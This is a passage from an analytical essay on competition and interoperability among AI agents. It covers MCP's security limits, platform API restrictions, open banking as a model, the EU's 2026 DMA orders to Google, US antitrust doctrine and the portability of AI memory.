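MCP may also have technical faults that limit how much it helps competition. Moure and colleagues point out that the protocol makes authorization optional, so a server can accept requests without checking what the sender is allowed to do. Requiring authorization wouldn't solve the whole problem, because MCP lets clients and servers connect without the advance registration that OAuth usually relies on. Nalley reports that Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, warned that attackers can exploit this by tricking users into granting them access.

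Defenders of MCP can fairly reply that any system in which agents act for people faces this difficulty, and that one fix to a shared protocol benefits everyone. The maintainers are moving towards metadata documents that identify each application, and have proposed registries of trusted software and tests of whether products follow the rules. But an identified publisher may still be dishonest. In October the Agentic AI Foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, said that member organizations were asking how agents authenticate and who is accountable for their actions.

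Established firms benefit as long as open protocols lack a good way to distinguish safe agents from malicious ones. A service that wants to turn away an unknown agent can cite a real risk, and it will more readily trust one from Google or OpenAI. Registries of trusted software would help users avoid malicious agents, but a newcomer would then need approval from whoever runs the registry.

### Code and command-line tools

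Some developers prefer to let agents write code or use text-based command-line tools instead of MCP, partly because MCP's tool descriptions take up space. In a hypothetical case, an agent connects to 10 servers with 20 tools each, and each description takes 200 tokens. If the client loads them all, the model has 40,000 tokens to read before the user has asked anything. Tool results also usually pass through the model, whereas a program can send data straight from one step to the next. Moure and colleagues accept that code may be more efficient for work that a company repeats often. O'Reilly notes that Unix commands have become a common language for agents more than 50 years after their invention.

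MCP clients can avoid much of this waste by loading tools only when the model needs them, as Anthropic's tool search does, along with a feature Microsoft describes for GitHub Copilot. Code can also work with MCP. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, which the company's technology chief mentioned when it joined the AAIF, the model writes a program that calls MCP tools. By 2026, then, the efficiency objection applied mainly to clients that load every tool in advance.

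Even if command-line tools replaced MCP, agents wouldn't necessarily become harder to switch. Many models can run GitHub's command-line tool, which depends on GitHub's API just as the MCP server does. O'Reilly doesn't mind when parts of an open system fall out of use, so long as people can easily move to something better. But command-line tools need a computer to run on. Someone using an assistant on a phone would usually depend on the AI company to supply one, so the tools would run on that company's servers.

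## Opening platform data and AI memory by law

MCP lets each service decide how much to share, so Moure and colleagues want the law to require more openness than companies would choose. Companies have more reason to hold data back once they sell their own AI products.

### Slack's limits and the missing profile

In May 2025 Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, reduced how quickly commercial apps could read conversations if it hadn't approved them for its marketplace. The new limit was one request a minute and 15 messages per request. At that rate an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages. That October Slack announced its own MCP server, which lets an agent search for the messages it needs. Search can answer many questions, but it doesn't let a rival build its own index of a company's full message history.

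Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion also limited API access for Glean, which gives AI tools context from a company's applications, while launching products that compete with Glean. Slack can point to a real risk, since every firm that holds a full copy of Slack customers' messages is another target for hackers. But the same limit protects Salesforce's AI products, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

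Even a broad API usually leaves out the profile that a platform has inferred about each user. Meta personalizes its chatbot with a person's Facebook and Instagram history, but in August 2025 it had no API that let the person transfer the full profile to another assistant. OpenAI didn't let developers fetch a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. A newcomer could try to infer the same things from raw data, but it would need the clicks and viewing times behind the profile, which APIs rarely include.

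### What Moure and colleagues would require

Their proposal would first apply to all major AI developers that control user memory and to the firms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital platforms. These firms would have to open their APIs to accredited developers, free of charge, for any data the user agrees to share. This would include data that users provide (such as posts and files), data that the firm observes (such as clicks and purchases), and inferences that materially shape the service (including AI memory).

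Read access would come first. Moure and colleagues also want guaranteed write access, so that an agent could send an email or schedule a meeting under narrow permissions that expire. Without write access, a rival agent could read users' calendars but couldn't change anything.

They propose a standard way for AI applications to expose memory through MCP, with security requirements built in. Users could keep their memory in a hub of their choice, which every assistant would read from and write to. If the market failed to deliver this, competition authorities could treat forcing users onto a company's own memory service as illegal tying. Separate rules on data use would bar the use of intimate conversations for advertising, let users correct or delete what an assistant has learned about them, and switch off long-term memory by default for sensitive subjects such as health.

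Moure and colleagues are too confident that existing privacy law already covers much of this when they write that AI memory "clearly falls within these frameworks". They explain in the same brief that the portability right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation typically excludes inferred data. California treats inferences as personal information that a company must disclose on request, but disclosing them to the user doesn't give a rival assistant a live connection to them.

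### What open banking shows

Moure and colleagues take open banking as their model, in which customers let other firms use their bank accounts through APIs. The EU's PSD2 directive requires banks to give licensed firms free, real-time access to account data and to let them start payments, so it covers both read and write access. The main US standard, FDX, is a voluntary common format for sharing financial data. It covers 660 types of data but excludes payments.

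Both approaches have spread. Moure and colleagues count 114 million customer connections through FDX-compatible APIs. This shows that sensitive data can move at scale, but it doesn't show that banks face more competition. Better evidence on competition comes from the economist Tania Babina and colleagues, who studied the 49 countries that had adopted open banking policies and found that adoption brought more financial start-ups into the market. In the UK, they found that consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses used it to find new lenders. Most of these services work alongside a bank account, so the main gain was that newcomers could build services on the banks' data. An order to open Gmail or Slack might similarly bring many new agents but lead few people to leave either service.

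The US experience also shows that a voluntary standard can't settle the price of access. In July 2025 JPMorgan told data aggregators, the firms that fetch account data for financial apps, that it would charge them for access. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued that aggregators strain banks' systems and create security risks. By November the aggregators behind more than 95% of requests for JPMorgan customers' data had signed contracts to pay the bank. FDX had standardized the data's format but let data holders set the price, and MCP does the same.

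A federal rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in October 2024 could have prevented the fees by requiring banks to share customers' data without charge. The bureau reopened the rule in August 2025 and asked whether banks should be able to charge. That October, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. These events support Moure and colleagues' concession that the US "may be moving backwards".

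### The EU's orders to Google

The closest real test of their proposals began on 16 July 2026, when the European Commission issued two binding decisions under the DMA. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), one requires Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. Android users should start to benefit in July 2027. The other requires Google to share search data with competing search engines from January 2027, and AI chatbots with search functions can qualify.

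The Android decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android describes. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, much as they say "Hey Google" now. With their consent, the assistant will be able to see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering food. Google must provide all this for free, and must offer any new function of these features to rivals as soon as its own services get it. Google must finish most of the work by 1 August 2027, but has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

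This is very close to the write access that Moure and colleagues want, and it weakens the advantage Gemini gets from being built into the phone. It does much less about Slack, because a rival assistant will be able to read an app's stored data, or use the actions the app offers to assistants, only if the app's developer has chosen to share them. The decision also leaves Gemini's memory inside Gemini.

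Google objects on security grounds. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them, and that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check. Apple (2026) raised similar concerns about the draft measures in May, including that voice activation could record people by accident. The Commission's answer is user consent for every feature and a certification scheme for the five most sensitive ones, including control of other apps. Google must decide on each application within four weeks and may not impose further commercial conditions.

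The certification scheme creates its own competition problem because Google helps decide which rivals qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival assistant needs most. Google can also approve or reject outside certifiers and temporarily suspend an assistant it believes is harming users. Some of the criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission ruled in an earlier decision about Apple that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over who benefits from interoperability. An agent that can operate every app on a phone could do great damage, but an independent certifier could deal with that risk without giving Google this power.

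The search decision addresses how much Google has learned from everyone's searches, which portable memory can't do. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google's earlier offer removed at least 90% of unique queries, excluded AI chatbots and attracted no meaningful uptake. Google must now share the queries people enter, the results they see and what they click on, at a price based on the cost of sharing.

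Google says this would expose private searches without adequate anonymization or users' consent. The Commission requires Google to remove names, account details and exact times, drop queries containing rare terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they receive data and at least once a year afterwards. They can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models. These safeguards look serious, but nobody will know how well they prevent people from being identified until outsiders test them.

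The conditions also limit who benefits. A search service needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have more than €50 million in investment. ChatGPT could easily meet these requirements, but a new start-up with little money couldn't.

Google appealed against both decisions in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported that Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order in the meantime. The first data was not due until January 2027, so by early December the orders had not yet produced any evidence about competition.

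### Refusing to deal in the United States

US law gives rivals much less help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company alleged that Verizon had handled rivals' orders badly to discourage people from switching to them. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its network, but the Supreme Court held that failing to do so properly didn't violate antitrust law. The court reasoned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to build something valuable, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms. It also worried that making rivals negotiate could help them collude.

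The court left a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and even refused to sell it tickets at full price. This suggested the company was giving up profit to weaken the rival. A developer that lost API access could argue that its case is similar because the platform used to allow that access. But it would also have to show that the platform had monopoly power and no ordinary business reason for the change, and security would usually be one.

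American courts can order a company to share data once they have found that it broke the law. In the case over Google's search monopoly, which the US government filed in 2020, Google asked the judge to delay such an order (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). The judge refused in May to pause the order, but said Google could try again once a competitor was ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). The licence terms, the security rules and the list of eligible competitors were still "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

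A platform may also be able to use the law to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court temporarily suspended the order later that month. If the judge's reasoning prevails, services could block browser automation even when the user has agreed to it. Moure and colleagues base their proposal on the opposite principle, that users should decide where their data goes.

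AI developers can also refuse to deal. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) examines companies that sell both access to a model and applications built on it. Anthropic, for example, supplies Claude to Cursor and competes with it through Claude Code. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, and Brookings reads this as covering applications as well as models. Besides the Windsurf episode, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 and xAI's in January 2026.

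Brookings doubts that such refusals would work for long, because application developers can switch to another leading model or a cheap Chinese open-weight one. The danger is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, might all exclude competitors at once. Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but thinks this would require a new law, which Congress is unlikely to pass. The rule would cover access to models, which MCP does not cover.

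### Whether to act before a monopoly forms

The law professor Jonathan Barnett thinks regulators should wait. In *Verizon v. Trinko*, the court worried that forced sharing could discourage investment. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) extends a similar concern to the partnerships that fund AI developers. He mainly criticizes "monopoly leverage", the theory that a company can use its dominance in one market to take over another. He argues that economists accept this theory only in specific circumstances, and that combining products often lowers costs or makes them work better together.

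Barnett's factual case begins with the history of digital markets, where leaders have often fallen suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable until the iPhone and Android arrived. In AI, several firms compete at every level, from chips to chatbots, and the big partnerships mostly leave developers free to work with others. Microsoft put billions into OpenAI, yet OpenAI went on to buy computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave, license its chatbot to Apple and undercut Microsoft's prices. Without money from a large platform, OpenAI might never have entered the market. If regulators blocked such deals, they could reduce competition by leaving model development to the few companies able to pay for it themselves.

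This is a good argument against banning partnerships before they have done any harm. It is weaker against duties to share user data, which would leave the partnerships and their funding alone. Barnett's evidence includes ChatGPT's 75% share of the US chatbot market in December 2025, which shows that a newcomer could beat Google, but memory could also help to protect such a lead.

The main reply to Barnett is that waiting can do harm, because markets that have tipped to one firm are hard to reopen. The Commission puts Google's share of European search at more than 90% "for decades", and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were still working out how to share its data in 2026. Nokia's fall doesn't fully answer this, because it took a new kind of phone, and customers may wait a long time for the next one. It is probably sensible to begin with duties that would do little harm if the fear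 of monopoly proves wrong, such as letting users export their memory. Free, real-time access to everything on a platform is a much bigger demand, and the case for it is stronger where a firm already dominates.

### Making memory portable

Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. US courts ask whether customers want the two products separately, and whether the seller has enough power over the first to force the second on them. Companies such as Mem0 and Supermemory already offer memory servers that work with several assistants, which is some evidence that memory is a separate product. But an assistant's memory affects how it handles every request, so its maker could argue that memory is part of a good assistant, like spellcheck in a word processor.

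Forcing would be even harder to prove. Users can switch off ChatGPT's memory, and a company that also let them connect an outside memory server could argue that they had a free choice. Even a successful case might not help people who want to leave, because it could make a company accept other memory services in future without making it hand over the information its own service had already gathered about them. Moure and colleagues are therefore right to treat tying claims as a last resort.

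In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion offered a voluntary alternative. Their joint letter, Interoperable Context (2026), commits them to expanding support for standards that let customers use the same documents, instructions and skills (reusable directions for a task) with different agents. A company could then try a new coding agent without rewriting the material it had prepared for the old one. These standards go beyond connecting tools to preserve some of what customers would otherwise lose by switching. Notion backed the letter despite its earlier limits on Glean.

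But the signatories also accept that users and platforms may expect conversation histories, memories and personalization to stay private within an agent. This exempts much of the context that Moure and colleagues worry about most. Privacy justifies keeping a person's memories from strangers, but not stopping that person from taking them elsewhere. The letter groups the user's interest in privacy with the platform's interest in keeping data, though the two conflict whenever someone wants to leave.

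Users can already move some of their data between assistants. ChatGPT lets them download their conversation history, and by March 2026 both Claude and Gemini had tools for importing memories from other assistants. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and then pastes the answer into the new one. Gemini can also import an uploaded archive of past chats. No law required Anthropic and Google to build the import tools. They built them to attract ChatGPT's users, so competition already provides part of what Moure and colleagues want from regulation.

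The results depend on what the old assistant writes down, and its summary may leave out inferences that the assistant uses. The copy also starts to go out of date immediately, so someone who uses two assistants would have to repeat the transfer regularly. A shared memory hub would keep both up to date.
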